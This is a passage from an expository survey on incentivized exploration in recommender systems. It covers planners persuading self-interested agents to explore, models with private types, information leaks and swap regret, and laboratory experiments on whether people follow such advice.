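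When types are private, a more varied group of agents can also make it harder for the planner to learn. If all the diners in the restaurant example were vegans, a single meal would reveal the state. With meat-eaters added, the planner could not interpret the rewards. Microsoft's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they'd really rather exploit)*, a summary of the paper for general readers, quotes Slivkins on a related problem, which is that most people who rate a new Steven Seagal film come from a small group of fans.

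Reported types are as good as public ones, even though the planner must make its recommendations before it learns the agent's type. In Immorlica and colleagues' scheme, the planner picks a type at random each round and recommends to that type what the public-types policy would. It recommends to every other type the best action given the prior and that one recommendation, so the full list reveals no more than that recommendation does. The planner keeps the round if the agent then reports the guessed type and discards it otherwise. Exploration takes longer by a factor equal to the number of types.

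When agents have private types, the planner can only offer a menu that lists an action for each type, and it sees the resulting action and reward without learning the agent's type. It has to estimate the distribution of outcomes that a menu produces, which no finite sample can determine exactly. The guarantee is therefore weaker, because agents must be willing to accept a small expected loss δ, and regret against the best explorable menu grows like log T.

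Dai, Qi and Jordan (2022), in *Incentive-Aware Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Markets*, study agents with private costs, such as time. Each agent sees one recommended product and takes it only if its expected reward covers the agent's cost. The planner spreads its recommendations at random over all products and learns from refusals as well as rewards. The paper proves sublinear regret, but its definition of regret compares the planner with the best product while holding fixed each agent's decision to accept or refuse. Refusals therefore add nothing to regret, even if every agent refuses.

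### Agents who see the person ahead of them

An agent who learns what others did may be able to work out why the planner is recommending an action. In the earlier example, action 2 succeeds with probability 0.1. Under the threshold policy, agent 2 tries it if the default's reward was at most 0.2, and agent 3 tries it if that reward was between 0.2 and 0.31. Now suppose that each agent can see which action the previous agent took, but not the reward. If agent 2 took the default and the planner tells agent 3 to take action 2, agent 3 knows that nobody has tried it, so the planner must be recommending it without knowing its reward. Agent 3 refuses, and so does every later agent in the same position. As a result, agents try action 2 in one case out of five, instead of always.

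In *Economic Recommendation Systems* (2015), Gal Bahar, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz studied agents who see the actions of some predecessors but not their rewards, and identified networks in which the planner can still do well. Their *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) presents a solution to a harder case they call the innkeeper's challenge, where each agent sees the previous agent's action and reward.

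An innkeeper with a shellfish allergy wants to know whether a new seafood restaurant is better than the familiar one. The inn has one room, so each guest meets the previous guest and hears where that guest ate and how the meal was. The new restaurant looks better at first, so guests go there by default, but it could lose them through bad luck.

Suppose a meal at the familiar place is worth 0.5. The new place pleases 70 per cent of guests if it is good and 30 per cent if it is bad, and the chance that it is good is 0.6. Its expected reward is 0.54, so guest 1 eats there. If that meal is bad, guest 2 would value the new place at 0.46 and go to the familiar one. Guest 3 would see this, work out the reason and do the same, as would everyone after. Even a good new restaurant therefore has a 30 per cent chance of losing all its customers after one meal. If guest 1 has a good meal and guests know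 their position in line, nobody leaves, because a later bad meal only cancels out the first good one.

The innkeeper might try to use only every other guest, since those guests never meet. But if guest 3 meets a guest 2 who ate at the familiar place, guest 3 can guess that guest 1 had a bad meal. The actual solution has three phases:

1. The innkeeper watches without interfering, for long enough to judge the new restaurant if everyone eats there. In the example, the innkeeper ends up knowing that it is good with probability 0.42. In the remaining cases it is good with probability 0.18 and bad with probability 0.40.
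2. If the news is good, the innkeeper announces it only 48 per cent of the time. Otherwise the innkeeper says just that a switching phase has begun. Good and bad are then equally likely, and a guest who knows only this expects 0.5 from either restaurant. During this phase, the innkeeper sends a guest to the new place whenever the previous guest ate at the familiar one, and to the familiar place whenever the previous guest had a bad meal at the new one.
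3. After a fixed number of switches in each direction, the innkeeper has enough data and recommends the better restaurant to everyone.

Guests follow the advice to switch because the number of switches is fixed. The same number of guests will meet someone who had a bad meal at the new restaurant whether it is good or bad. Guests arrive in random order, so meeting such a person is not evidence about the restaurant's quality, and the guest remains indifferent.

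The number of guests needed to complete the switches has no upper limit, so the innkeeper has to cap the phase. The cap slightly upsets the balance, because bad meals are rarer at a good restaurant, so the switches are more likely to be incomplete there. Small payments restore the balance. The innkeeper can keep total payments below any positive budget, but a smaller budget requires more guests. In the example, guests would average 0.56 in the long run without the innkeeper and close to 0.62 with the innkeeper.

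### When half of the agents have seen everything

The innkeeper knows what each guest has heard, but the traffic app can't tell which drivers have heard a report on the radio. Chakarov and colleagues study this problem in the example where the default action's reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. Without leaks, the planner finishes exploring with agent 3. Leaks can be added to the example by giving each agent a 50 per cent chance of seeing the whole history.

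If the planner knows which agents have extra information, little changes. The planner recommends the actions those agents would choose for themselves and uses the usual policy for the rest.

The planner may not know which agents are informed about what the default paid. If the default paid 0.6, an informed agent would not follow a recommendation to take action 2, which it expects to pay only 0.4. Since any agent might be informed, a planner that gives only advice every possible recipient would follow can never recommend a first trial of action 2 when the default paid more than 0.4. Action 2 then goes untried in the same cases as under full disclosure, so regret is again 0.072 per agent, however many agents there are.

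The planner can avoid this by accepting that some agents will refuse. It starts with the same recommendations as before. If an agent ignores one, the planner repeats it to each new agent until one follows it. Informed agents refuse blind trials, but uninformed agents accept them, and an uninformed agent arrives within two rounds on average. By my arithmetic, total regret is about 0.58 for a line of any length, compared with 0.51 when nothing leaks.

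The published proof that uninformed agents follow recommendations wrongly assumes that the recommended action is the agent's best choice at every stage of the policy. If the planner is repeating a recommendation that an informed agent refused, the default's reward must be above 0.4, and an uninformed agent would do better to take the default. The result still holds in this example because the agent can't tell whether the recommendation is a repeat. On average, agent 3 gains about 0.02 by taking action 2 when told to, and agent 4 gains about 0.11, counting cases where action 2 isn't recommended as zero.

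If more than about 64 per cent of agents were informed, agent 3 would refuse too. The planner could then keep uninformed agents willing, however few they are, by recommending action 2 in only 70 per cent of the cases where nobody has tried it yet. If every agent sees the history, the planner cannot steer them, because they all take the default when its reward exceeds 0.4, whatever the planner says.

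### Agents who avoid only clearly worse actions

To cover such cases, Chakarov and colleagues replace obedience with the weaker assumption that an agent may choose any undominated action, which they call Pareto-optimal behaviour. An action is dominated if some other action is at least as good in every situation the agent considers possible and better in at least one. These situations include every way earlier agents might reasonably have behaved. The planner may send any message.

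The planner can also handle ties between actions. Suppose the default always pays 0.5 and action 2 pays anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 may choose either, and agent 2 has no basis for assigning probabilities to that choice. The planner can still get both actions tried by the second round. If agent 1 took action 2, the planner tells agent 2 the reward. If agent 1 took the default, the planner sends agent 2 a random number between 0.5 and 1. A number above 0.5 is therefore either a real reward, in which case action 2 is better, or noise, in which case the two have equal expected rewards. The default is dominated, so agent 2 takes action 2. A number below 0.5 must be a real reward, so agent 2 takes the default.

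The paper compares three kinds of agent across five examples. The table shows whether the planner can achieve sublinear regret.

| Example | Agents follow advice only if it is the one undominated action | Agents follow any undominated advice | Agents choose any undominated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions tied at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Half of the agents privately know the history | No | No | Yes |
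| All agents privately know the history | No | No | No |
| Two possible priors, two actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two possible priors, three actions | No | Yes | No |

Each row is a single example, so a "yes" does not mean that the planner succeeds in every case of that kind. In the second row, agents who choose freely seem easier to manage than agents who obey, because the two advice columns restrict the planner to recommendations that no recipient has reason to refuse, while the last column allows messages that some agents will ignore.

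The last two rows involve agents who consider more than one prior possible. Suppose there are two actions. One succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but nobody knows which is which. Agent 1 tries either one. If it succeeds, the planner recommends it to everyone else, and if it fails, the planner recommends the other.

With three actions, agents who choose freely can do worse than obedient ones. Suppose one of the first two actions gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0, and nobody knows which. The third gives 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. An obedient agent would try action 1 when told to, which would reveal the rewards of both action 1 and action 2. But agents who choose freely may all stick with action 3 even if it gives 0.25, because each of the others might give 0. If nobody has tried the first two actions, no message from the planner can rule this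 out. The average loss is then 0.125 per agent.

Small imperfections in how agents choose can also stop exploration. Suppose agents will take any action whose expected payoff is within 0.01 of the best, as a driver might ignore a route that saves only a few seconds. The default pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and action 2 pays 0.495 or 0.5025 with equal probability. If agents always chose the action with the highest expected payoff, the first would try the default, and the next would switch if it paid 0. But agents with this tolerance may all take action 2, since its expected payoff is only 0.00125 lower. Then nobody discovers whether the default pays 1, and agents lose 0.25 each on average. A smaller tolerance does not help, because the example can be rescaled to match.

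The damage is smaller if each agent is careless but believes that all earlier agents optimized exactly. The planner can then limit the extra regret to roughly the tolerance per agent, partly by sending invented results that agents believe because they think exploration is already complete. Chakarov and colleagues leave open the case of noisy rewards and the general question of which leaks still allow exploration.

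### Private evidence that the planner wants to collect

In all these models the planner sees the rewards. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, study a planner who sees only the agents' choices. Each agent gets one private signal, guesses which of two equally likely states, high or low, is true, and earns 1 for a correct guess. The planner never sees the signals or the true state, but decides how much of the record of past guesses to show each agent and can offer a subsidy for one of the guesses.

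Learning is efficient here if the expected number of wrong guesses in an infinite line of agents is finite. Whether this happens without a planner depends on how common very strong signals are. Let q be an agent's belief in the high state based on its signal alone, and suppose the probability that q is below x shrinks like x^α as x approaches 0. Learning is efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient if α is 1 or more. If q is uniform between 0 and 1, α is 1, so learning is inefficient.

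Brandl and colleagues prove that when α is at least 1, no disclosure policy can make learning efficient. Suppose q is uniform and the record of past guesses puts the chance of the high state at 99 per cent. An agent who sees this record guesses low only if q is below 0.01. If the state is low, this happens only 2 per cent of the time, so agents can keep wrongly guessing high for a long time, and the planner learns very little from each guess. An agent who sees no record relies entirely on its signal, so the planner learns much more from its guess, but that guess is wrong a quarter of the time.

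This standard is much stricter than sublinear regret. With uniform signals, the chance that agent t guesses wrong falls roughly like 1/t, so the expected number of errors over T agents grows only like log T and the average error per agent goes to zero.

Hiding some of the record can still help. Suppose signals are right two times in three, except for very rare signals that reveal the state. Under full disclosure, everyone copies agent 1 until a revealing signal arrives, so the crowd starts out wrong a third of the time. If the planner hides agent 1's guess from agent 2, that share falls to about 7 in 27. Agent 2 is no worse off, because its own signal is as reliable as agent 1's guess.

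A subsidy for guessing against the crowd makes agents rely more on their own signals. But an agent who turns it down and joins the crowd gives stronger evidence that the crowd is right, so the next offer has to be larger. For learning to be efficient, the planner must offer infinitely many agents subsidies arbitrarily close to 1, the full value of a correct guess, and the total of these offers exceeds any finite budget.

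The planner rarely has to pay, however. In the 99 per cent example, an offer of 0.8 for guessing low raises the agent's cut-off for q from 0.01 to 0.083. If the crowd is wrong, the chance that an agent goes against it rises from 2 to 16 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of agents take the offer, so the expected payment is about 0.007. With a suitable plan of offers, the planner can make learning efficient while keeping the expected total payment as small as it likes, even under full disclosure.

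The agents' incentives are the obstacle, since a planner who could dictate how agents respond to their signals could make learning efficient without paying anything. Brandl and colleagues cite a result that learning becomes efficient even without a planner when agents slightly underrate one another's signals, because they then trust their own evidence for longer.

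## A planner who does not know what agents believe

Most of the policies so far rely on a number computed from the prior, such as a threshold, a trial probability or a group size. If agents' beliefs differ from what the planner assumes, they may not follow its recommendations. In the noisy-reward example, action 2 had a prior mean of 0.4, and the default's success rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three trials of the default, the planner could hide one trial of action 2 in each group of three agents. Suppose agents still expect 0.5 from the default but are surer of it, as if they had already seen nine successes and nine failures. Even three failures would lower their estimate only to 10/23, or about 0.43. This is still above 0.4, so they would ignore a recommendation to try action 2 whatever the three trials showed.

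### Knowing only the order and some bounds

Mansour and colleagues call an algorithm "detail-free" if it needs only limited knowledge of the prior. Theirs is the policy, mentioned earlier, whose regret bound holds for every value of the means. The planner has to know:

- the order of the actions by prior mean,
- the lowest prior mean, to within a factor of two,
- an upper bound on a number N that measures how hard the agents are to persuade.

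The means must be independent, rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and agents must believe that each mean could take any value in that range. Apart from these conditions, the priors can have any shape.

The planner cannot work out what an agent would believe after seeing the data, so it uses plain averages. With two actions, it first collects default trials. If their average is below m₂ by at least a safety margin, the planner treats action 2 as the better action, and otherwise the default. The margin allows for the difference between the average and an agent's own estimate. The planner then hides trials of action 2 among recommendations of the better action, as in hidden exploration. The published rule uses m₂ itself, so a planner who knows m₂ only roughly would have to use the lowest value m₂ could have.

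A planner who knows less about agents' beliefs needs more time. In the example, the best margin is about 0.13, so the proof requires 564 initial trials of the default and groups of 31 agents. A planner who knew the prior could use groups of three. These figures depend on the prior only through the two means and the chance that the default's mean is below 0.2, so the planner has to bound one probability instead of knowing the whole distribution.

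With more actions, the planner treats action i as the best only if every action between the default and i has beaten the default and fallen short of mᵢ, each by the margin. Requiring the default to come last removes only cases in which it looks bad. In the remaining cases it looks at least as good as it did under the prior, so agents told to take it are willing to. Results that meet these conditions become rare as the number of actions grows, which makes the groups longer.

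Once the planner has enough trials of every action, it recommends the remaining actions in turn and drops any whose average reward trails the leader's by more than about √(log T / n) after n trials each. An agent told to take action 2 knows that either action 2 is the only one left or several remain. If several remain, they are nearly equal, because an action with a clear lead would already have eliminated the others. The agent then loses little by following the recommendation, and the expected gain from the chance that action 2 is the only one left outweighs that loss.

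The race can begin only after a long initial stage of trials. If action 2's mean has a Beta prior with parameters 2 and 3, which also averages 0.4, the proof requires about 8,400 × log T trials of each action. For a line of a million agents, that is about 116,000 trials, and collecting them in groups of 31 would take 3.6 million agents. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a line that short. A planner who is unsure of N can choose a large value and keep agents willing to follow recommendations, but the length of the initial stage grows with the square of N.

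Agents may also have different priors and need not know their own exactly, as when everyone starts from the same beliefs and then hears a private rumour. But all agents must rank the actions in the same order, so the result does not cover two drivers who disagree about which road is usually faster. Each agent must also be confident that its own prior is within the planner's bounds. Mansour and colleagues would ideally like the planner to ask agents what they believe, but agents might then have reasons to misreport, and they leave that problem open.

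### Swap regret

Ramalingam and colleagues drop even the agreed order. Their starting point is a performance measure that researchers developed for learning algorithms without recommendations in mind. Take a finished sequence of recommendations and replace every recommendation of action a with some other action b throughout. Do this for each action, choosing the most profitable replacement or none. Swap regret is the total gain:

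Swap regret is Σₐ max_b Σ ( u_{t,b} − u_{t,a} ), where the inner sum covers the rounds t in which the planner recommended a.

Here u_{t,a} is the reward that action a gives in round t, whether or not anyone takes it. Ordinary regret allows only one replacement, taking the same action in every round.

The following six rounds have zero swap regret.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
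| Recommendation | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 2 | Action 1 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| Reward of action 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of action 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The planner recommended action 2 in rounds 2, 3 and 6. Action 2 gave a total of 2 in those rounds, and action 1 would have given 1. The planner recommended action 1 in rounds 1, 4 and 5, where it gave a total of 2 and action 2 would have given 1. Replacing either action with the other in all the rounds where it was recommended would have lowered the total, even though the recommendations in rounds 2 and 4 were wrong.

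Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the six rounds. If the planner recommends action 2, the agent must be in round 2, 3 or 6. It expects 2/3 from following and 1/3 from switching, so it follows. BIC requires each recommendation to be the agent's best choice in its own round. Zero swap regret requires this only on average over all the rounds with the same recommendation, which is enough for this agent to follow because it does not know its round.

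A real agent does not know the rewards, so it has to consider every reward table it thinks possible. If an algorithm had zero swap regret on every table, the agent could not expect to gain by disobeying, whatever probabilities it assigned to the tables. Even agents with opposite opinions would follow the algorithm's recommendations, so the planner would not need to know what they believe.

An agent may consider some rounds more likely than others. Multiplying each round's term by the probability the agent assigns to that round gives weighted swap regret, and the same argument applies.

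Low ordinary regret does not give this protection when there are three or more actions. Suppose the planner recommends actions 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and the rewards of the three actions are (0.5, 1, 0), then (0, 0.5, 1), then (1, 0, 0.5). Following the recommendations earns 1.5 in total, and so does taking any single action all three times, so ordinary regret is zero. But an agent would earn twice as much by taking action 2 when told 1, action 3 when told 2, or action 1 when told 3.

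### When regret is small but not zero

No algorithm that has to explore can have zero swap regret. Suppose its weighted swap regret is at most r, which is then an average loss per round. An agent told to take action a can expect to gain at most r divided by the probability of being told a. If the planner hardly ever recommends an action, most of those rare recommendations could be exploration, and the agent could be right to refuse. Ramalingam and colleagues rule this out with three assumptions about each agent's beliefs:

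- The agent is unsure of its place in line, and its uncertainty covers many more than √T positions.
- For every action, the agent sees a probability of at least α that this action beats each of the others by at least Δ, averaged over the positions it considers possible.
- The agent believes that no action's mean reward changes by more than a small amount ρ from one round to the next.

These conditions apply only to the agents' beliefs. The real rewards can follow any pattern, and agents can be wrong about everything, including their place in the order of arrival.

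If action a really is best by Δ throughout, every recommendation of another action loses at least Δ, so these can make up at most a share r/Δ of the total. The agent therefore expects to hear "action a" with probability at least α(1 − r/Δ), which limits its gain from disobeying to

r / ( α(1 − r/Δ) ).

The full theorem adds terms for random noise and for changing rewards. When rewards change slowly, the planner can also use algorithms with low ordinary regret, which are easier to build if the planner sees only the reward of the chosen action. The three-action example above needed rewards that swung widely from round to round.

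Following the recommendations is then an approximate Bayes Nash equilibrium. If everyone else follows them, no agent expects to gain more than some small ε by responding differently to any recommendation.

It holds even when beliefs conflict. Suppose one action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. One agent is 80 per cent sure that action 1 is the better one, and another is 80 per cent sure that it is action 2. The algorithm recommends the worse action, whichever it is, in a share x of rounds. For the first agent, the probability of hearing "action 2" when it is the better action is 0.2(1 − x), and the probability of hearing it when it is the worse action is 0.8x, so the agent follows the advice as long as x is at most 0.2. The same limit applies to the second agent when it hears "action 1". The detail-free algorithm does not work for these two agents, because they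 disagree about which action is better.

Agents with stronger beliefs are harder to persuade. An agent who is 99 per cent sure that action 1 is best follows a recommendation of action 2 only if x is at most 0.01. If x were 0.02, this agent would expect to lose 0.27 by following the recommendation, although the algorithm's average loss is only 0.016 per round.

### Adaptive regret and the rates

The planner doesn't know which positions each agent considers possible, so it needs low regret over every range of positions an agent might have in mind. It can get this from an algorithm with low adaptive regret, which means low ordinary regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. Ramalingam and colleagues use an existing algorithm, Exp4.S, which keeps each action's weight large enough to recover if conditions change. With K actions, its regret over any stretch is at most about √(TK log(TK)).

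If an agent thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere in a window of L positions, the average regret it faces is that figure divided by L. This average goes to zero when L grows faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the agent's uncertainty must cover more than √T positions.

The paper suggests that customers can know their place to within roughly 500. This fits a window of 1,000, the square root of a million, but the bounds need far wider windows. The table covers a million agents, two actions, α = Δ = 0.2 and beliefs that rewards never change. It sets the constant in the regret bound, which the paper leaves unspecified, to 1.

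| Positions the agent considers possible | Average regret per round | Most the agent could gain by disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 300,000 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.054 | 0.47 |
| 30,000 | 0.180 | No useful bound |

A planner who expects narrower windows can tune Exp4.S to a length L, lowering regret over windows of that length to about √(LK log(LK)). The bound for a window of 100,000 then falls from 0.47 to 0.15, and for a window of 10,000 it is 0.64. Adding up the windows gives total regret of about T√(K/L), leaving out logarithms. This is sublinear as long as L grows with T, though Ramalingam and colleagues warn that the local guarantee does not in general imply sublinear regret over the whole line. The drawback of this tuning is that total regret grows faster. With windows of 10,000, the bound on it rises from about 5,400 to about 44,500.

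The result also covers agents with more complicated beliefs about their place. If an agent's belief is a mixture of windows, its expected gain from disobeying is a weighted average of its gains under each window, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. This includes an agent who has no idea of its place, because its belief can be treated as a mixture of shorter windows.

This also relaxes the condition on changing rewards, since rewards need to be nearly constant only within each short window. If the windows are slightly longer than √T, rewards can change by almost 1/√T per round. Over the whole line of agents, an action could then go from worst to best and back many times. At realistic sizes, rewards have less room to change. With a window of 100,000 and Exp4.S tuned to it, letting rewards change by up to one millionth per round raises the bound from 0.15 to 0.63.

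### Uncertainty about place instead of a known prior

The approach fails if agents know exactly which round they are in. Each agent then puts all its probability on one round, and low average regret does not guarantee low regret in any single round. In the six-round table, an agent who knew it was in round 2 and knew the rewards would refuse action 2. An agent who knows it is first has even less reason to follow a recommendation, because the planner has no data yet, so the agent takes whichever action it prefers. A platform could cause this failure by displaying how many customers it has served.

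Policies that are BIC for known places are safer in this respect. Mansour and colleagues point out that such a policy stays BIC whatever agents believe about their round, and that the planner can even announce the round.

In return, when agents do not know their place in the order, the planner can explore in cases where it otherwise could not. In an earlier example, action 2's mean was equally likely to be 0.1 above the default's or 0.3 below it, and no policy could get agents who knew their place to try it. Suppose instead that nobody knows their place, and the planner has a share f of agents try action 2, then recommends the better action to everyone else. An agent told to take action 2 weighs an expected loss of 0.1f from exploring against an expected gain of 0.05(1 − f) from taking the better action. The agent will follow the recommendation as long as f is at most one third.

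Mansour and colleagues note, in their work on groups of agents, that agents' beliefs about the planner depend on when they arrive, because they know the planner is learning. Agents who are unsure of their place in the order of arrival average over these beliefs, as they did when Kremer and colleagues grouped them into blocks.

The trade suits a large, established service better than a new one, because the planner needs early customers most, and they usually know they are early. If they wrongly believe they could be anywhere in the line, they will follow recommendations because doing so is in their interest according to that belief, but they bear the expected loss from trials they think have probably already happened.

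### What "approximate" gives up

An approximate equilibrium limits what an agent could gain by disobeying, but the agent may still disobey. If agents disobey for small gains, the algorithm no longer gets the trials it recommends, and its regret guarantee no longer applies.

For agents who believe that rewards never change, this weakness disappears once regret is low enough. Consider the average gain from following a recommendation of action a, counting rounds with other recommendations as zero. With probability at least α, action a is best by Δ, and following gains at least Δ − r on average. Otherwise, following loses at most r. The overall gain is at least αΔ − r, so following is strictly better whenever r is below αΔ. In the table, αΔ is 0.04, so following is strictly better for agents in the first two rows. With slowly changing rewards, the same argument works if regret, noise and change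 over the window are together small compared with αΔ. The published theorem states only the approximate version.

Equilibrium also assumes that everyone else follows the planner's recommendations. When agents know their place in line, a BIC policy doesn't need this assumption, at least if its recommendations are strictly better than the alternatives. Agent 1 follows because of the prior alone, agent 2 can therefore count on agent 1 to follow, and so on. Agents who don't know their place can't reason this way, because none of them knows they are first. If they expect others to ignore the planner, they have no guarantee that its advice is good.

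Near-ties are also a risk, because a bound on ε still lets agents who ignore tiny differences take whichever action they like. Chakarov and colleagues give an example with such agents.

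## Whether people follow such recommendations

All the guarantees so far depend on agents working out what a recommendation implies and acting on it. No published laboratory or field experiment appears to have tested this with a full exploration policy. In experiments that test parts of the idea, people usually follow advice, but less reliably than the theory assumes.

*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) comes closest to a sequential test. One person at a time repeatedly chose a route through simulated traffic, with a recommended route and a rating on the screen. But the experimenters instructed participants to follow the recommendation with a likelihood proportional to the rating, so the results can't show whether people would follow it without being told to.

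The problem the planner is trying to solve, that people explore too little, also appears in laboratory experiments. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) found behaviour consistent with free-riding when one person's experiments also informed others. In an experiment by Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues (2021), people entered a risky market more often when only entrants could see what it paid. Hudja reports in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation* that even people who explore for their own benefit often give up earlier than theory predicts.

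### Advice for the good of the group

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the 'Greater Good'*, tested recommendations that serve a group but may not suit the person who receives them. They put 2,600 online participants into groups of four. Each participant chose between options A and B, which had two places each. A computer then went through the group in random order and gave each person their choice if a place remained.

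Option A was worth 300 points to everyone, while option B's value varied from person to person. In Scenario 1, B was worth 100, 300 or 500 points, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. In Scenario 2, each value was 100 points lower. Some participants knew only these odds (no information), some knew exactly what B was worth to them (full information), and others knew the odds and received a recommendation (partial information). The computer, which knew all four values, assigned the options to maximize the group's total, and participants knew this.

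A recommendation to take B raises B's expected value by 74 points. In Scenario 1 this makes B worth 374 points, more than A, so theory predicts that selfish people will all follow the recommendation. In Scenario 2 it makes B worth 274, still less than A, so theory predicts that they will all refuse, even though the group would benefit if they accepted.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
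| Chose B with no information | 34% | 14% |
| Chose B when told to take B | 69% | 38% |
| Chose A when told to take A | 80% | 95% |
| Group total, no information | 1,195 | 1,010 |
| Group total, recommendation | 1,262 | 1,031 |
| Group total, full information | 1,278 | 1,077 |
| Highest possible total, on average | 1,348 | 1,148 |

Participants chose the recommended option about 71 per cent of the time. In Scenario 1, recommendations raised the group's total compared with no information (p = 0.002), but achieved less than half of the possible gain. The difference between recommendations and full information could easily be due to chance (p = 0.218). In Scenario 2, full information did better than recommendations (p = 0.005), and recommendations did not significantly improve on no information (p = 0.381). The paper's introduction says recommendations did as well as full information in Scenario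 2, but the test results contradict this. The comparison with no information is the least certain, because only 80 groups were in that condition.

Simulations by Dasgupta and colleagues show that recommendations do better than full information only if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of people follow them. In Scenario 1, 74 per cent did, which is close to that threshold.

They attribute much of the compliance against self-interest in Scenario 2 to misunderstanding. About two thirds of the participants who received recommendations got at least one comprehension question wrong. In Scenario 2, 77 per cent of these participants chose A, the better option for themselves, compared with 85 per cent of those who made no mistakes. Misunderstanding can be only part of the explanation, since 15 per cent of those who made no mistakes chose B. Altruism seems to matter little, as fewer than 1 per cent mentioned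 it when explaining their choices.

The experiment shows how people respond to advice that reveals only part of what the adviser knows, but not how they respond to exploration. Everyone chose at the same time, the computer knew all the values from the start, and nobody learned from anyone else's outcome. A person who accepts B in Scenario 2 gives up 26 points on average for others, much as an explorer does, but the others gain a better place rather than information. A BIC policy would also never recommend such a sacrifice, because following its advice must be in people's own interest on average. Scenario 1 is the fairer comparison, since following the advice there was in participants' own interest, and a quarter of them still refused.

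### What refusals would cost a planner

Refusals on this scale would slow exploration but not stop it. Suppose that, in the earlier example where action 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4, 26 per cent of agents told to take action 2 take the default instead, whatever the data. The planner can repeat an ignored recommendation to the next agent, so each trial takes about 1.35 agents on average instead of one. Agent 3 still gains about 0.04 on average by following the recommendation.

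The larger loss comes after exploration has ended. If 26 per cent of agents go on ignoring good advice to take action 2, the average loss is 0.052 per agent, however long the line is. That is nearly three quarters of what perfectly rational agents lose under full disclosure. The planner could reduce this loss by publishing all the results, starting on a date fixed in advance by which exploration is almost certainly complete. Showing people the evidence seems to help. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, 83 per cent of fully informed participants made the best choice for themselves in both scenarios, compared with 57 per cent of those who received recommendations.

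### Thin margins and being singled out

Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested whether people follow recommendations when, in theory, they should. In the first experiment, 432 participants played in pairs, and each decided whether to invest. Investing paid off only in a good state, which had a probability of one half, and without advice it lost money on average. A computer recommended investing whenever the state was good and sometimes when it was bad. Participants saw the exact probabilities.

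Ziegler varied how often the computer gave bad advice. At the lowest level, a participant told to invest could expect to earn at least 22 points more than the 170 points from not investing, and participants followed about 90 per cent of all recommendations. At the middle level, the expected gain was less than five points, and the share fell to 78 per cent. At the highest level, following meant an expected loss, yet participants still followed 66 per cent of the time.

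The drop at the middle level matters because the best exploration policies leave agents no margin and, as Chakarov and colleagues note, rely on them to comply anyway. A planner could instead leave a margin of about 13 per cent, as at Ziegler's lowest level. In the example above, this would lower agent 2's threshold from 0.8 to about 0.71. Agent 3 could still test action 2 in all the remaining cases, with a margin of about 14 per cent, so exploration would end just as early.

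Ziegler also compared public advice, which was the same for both participants, with private advice. Under private advice, at most one of the pair received a recommendation to invest when the state was bad, and neither could see the other's advice. Theory predicts equal compliance at the two lower levels, but participants followed public advice about five percentage points more often.

Ziegler attributes about 61 per cent of public advice's advantage to complexity and the rest to a reaction to being singled out. Participants given private advice were unsure what their partner had heard, made more mistakes in the quiz and behaved more erratically. Those who received bad private advice in the first round were about 13 percentage points less likely to follow recommendations in later rounds. Bad first-round advice had almost no such effect when it was public and both partners received it. Ziegler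 had not planned these analyses in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

This kind of complexity should matter less in the basic exploration model, where an agent's reward does not depend on what others do. Being singled out could matter more, since the planner has to send some agents on trials and not others. Resentment has no consequences in the model because no agent comes back. Ziegler's participants, by contrast, played 20 rounds with each version of the advice and learned after every round what their partner had been told. Regular users of an app are somewhere between the model's agents and Ziegler's participants.

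### Advice from an algorithm that explores

*Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people accept advice that is visibly exploratory. The 587 participants tried to earn as many points as possible in 70 choices among ten boxes. Each box's rewards varied randomly around its own average. Participants first played alone. Most then played again with an algorithm that highlighted one box before each choice, while a control group continued without advice.

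The algorithm scored each box by its estimated average plus a bonus for uncertainty, and recommended the box with the highest score. The bonus was small in the exploitative version, medium in the balanced version and large in the explorative version. In simulations without people, all three versions earned 61 or 62 points per choice.

| | No advice | Exploitative | Balanced | Explorative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
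| Average points per choice | 58.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Switches between boxes | 22 | 15 | 17 | 26 |
| Choices that matched the advice | – | 57 | 54 | 35 |

The last two rows are counts out of 70 choices. The paper calls the matches percentages in one place, but its regressions are consistent only with counts.

The explorative algorithm performed about as well as the others, but participants who had it matched its advice only half the time. Their scores were not significantly better than the control group's (p = 0.074), unlike those of the other two groups. A match does not prove that someone followed the advice, since an exploitative algorithm often recommends the box that a person would have chosen anyway. Bao and colleagues found that whether a person's own style resembled the algorithm's mattered little once they accounted for how often the algorithm changed its recommendation. They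 suggest that people take consistent advice as a sign of expertise.

These participants had more reason than the planner's agents to accept exploratory advice, because they kept the benefit of what they learned. But the algorithm had no information that they lacked, so it could not hide exploratory recommendations among better-informed ones. An agent who receives only one recommendation also cannot notice inconsistent advice, whereas a returning customer could.

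### Beliefs, promises and explanations

Ziegler's participants updated their beliefs almost as Bayesians would. After a recommendation to invest, they underestimated the chance of a good state by about eight percentage points, and their choices were close to the best response to their beliefs. Dasgupta and colleagues' participants seem to have reasoned less carefully. When asked to explain their choices, about half ignored the recommendation or didn't mention it.

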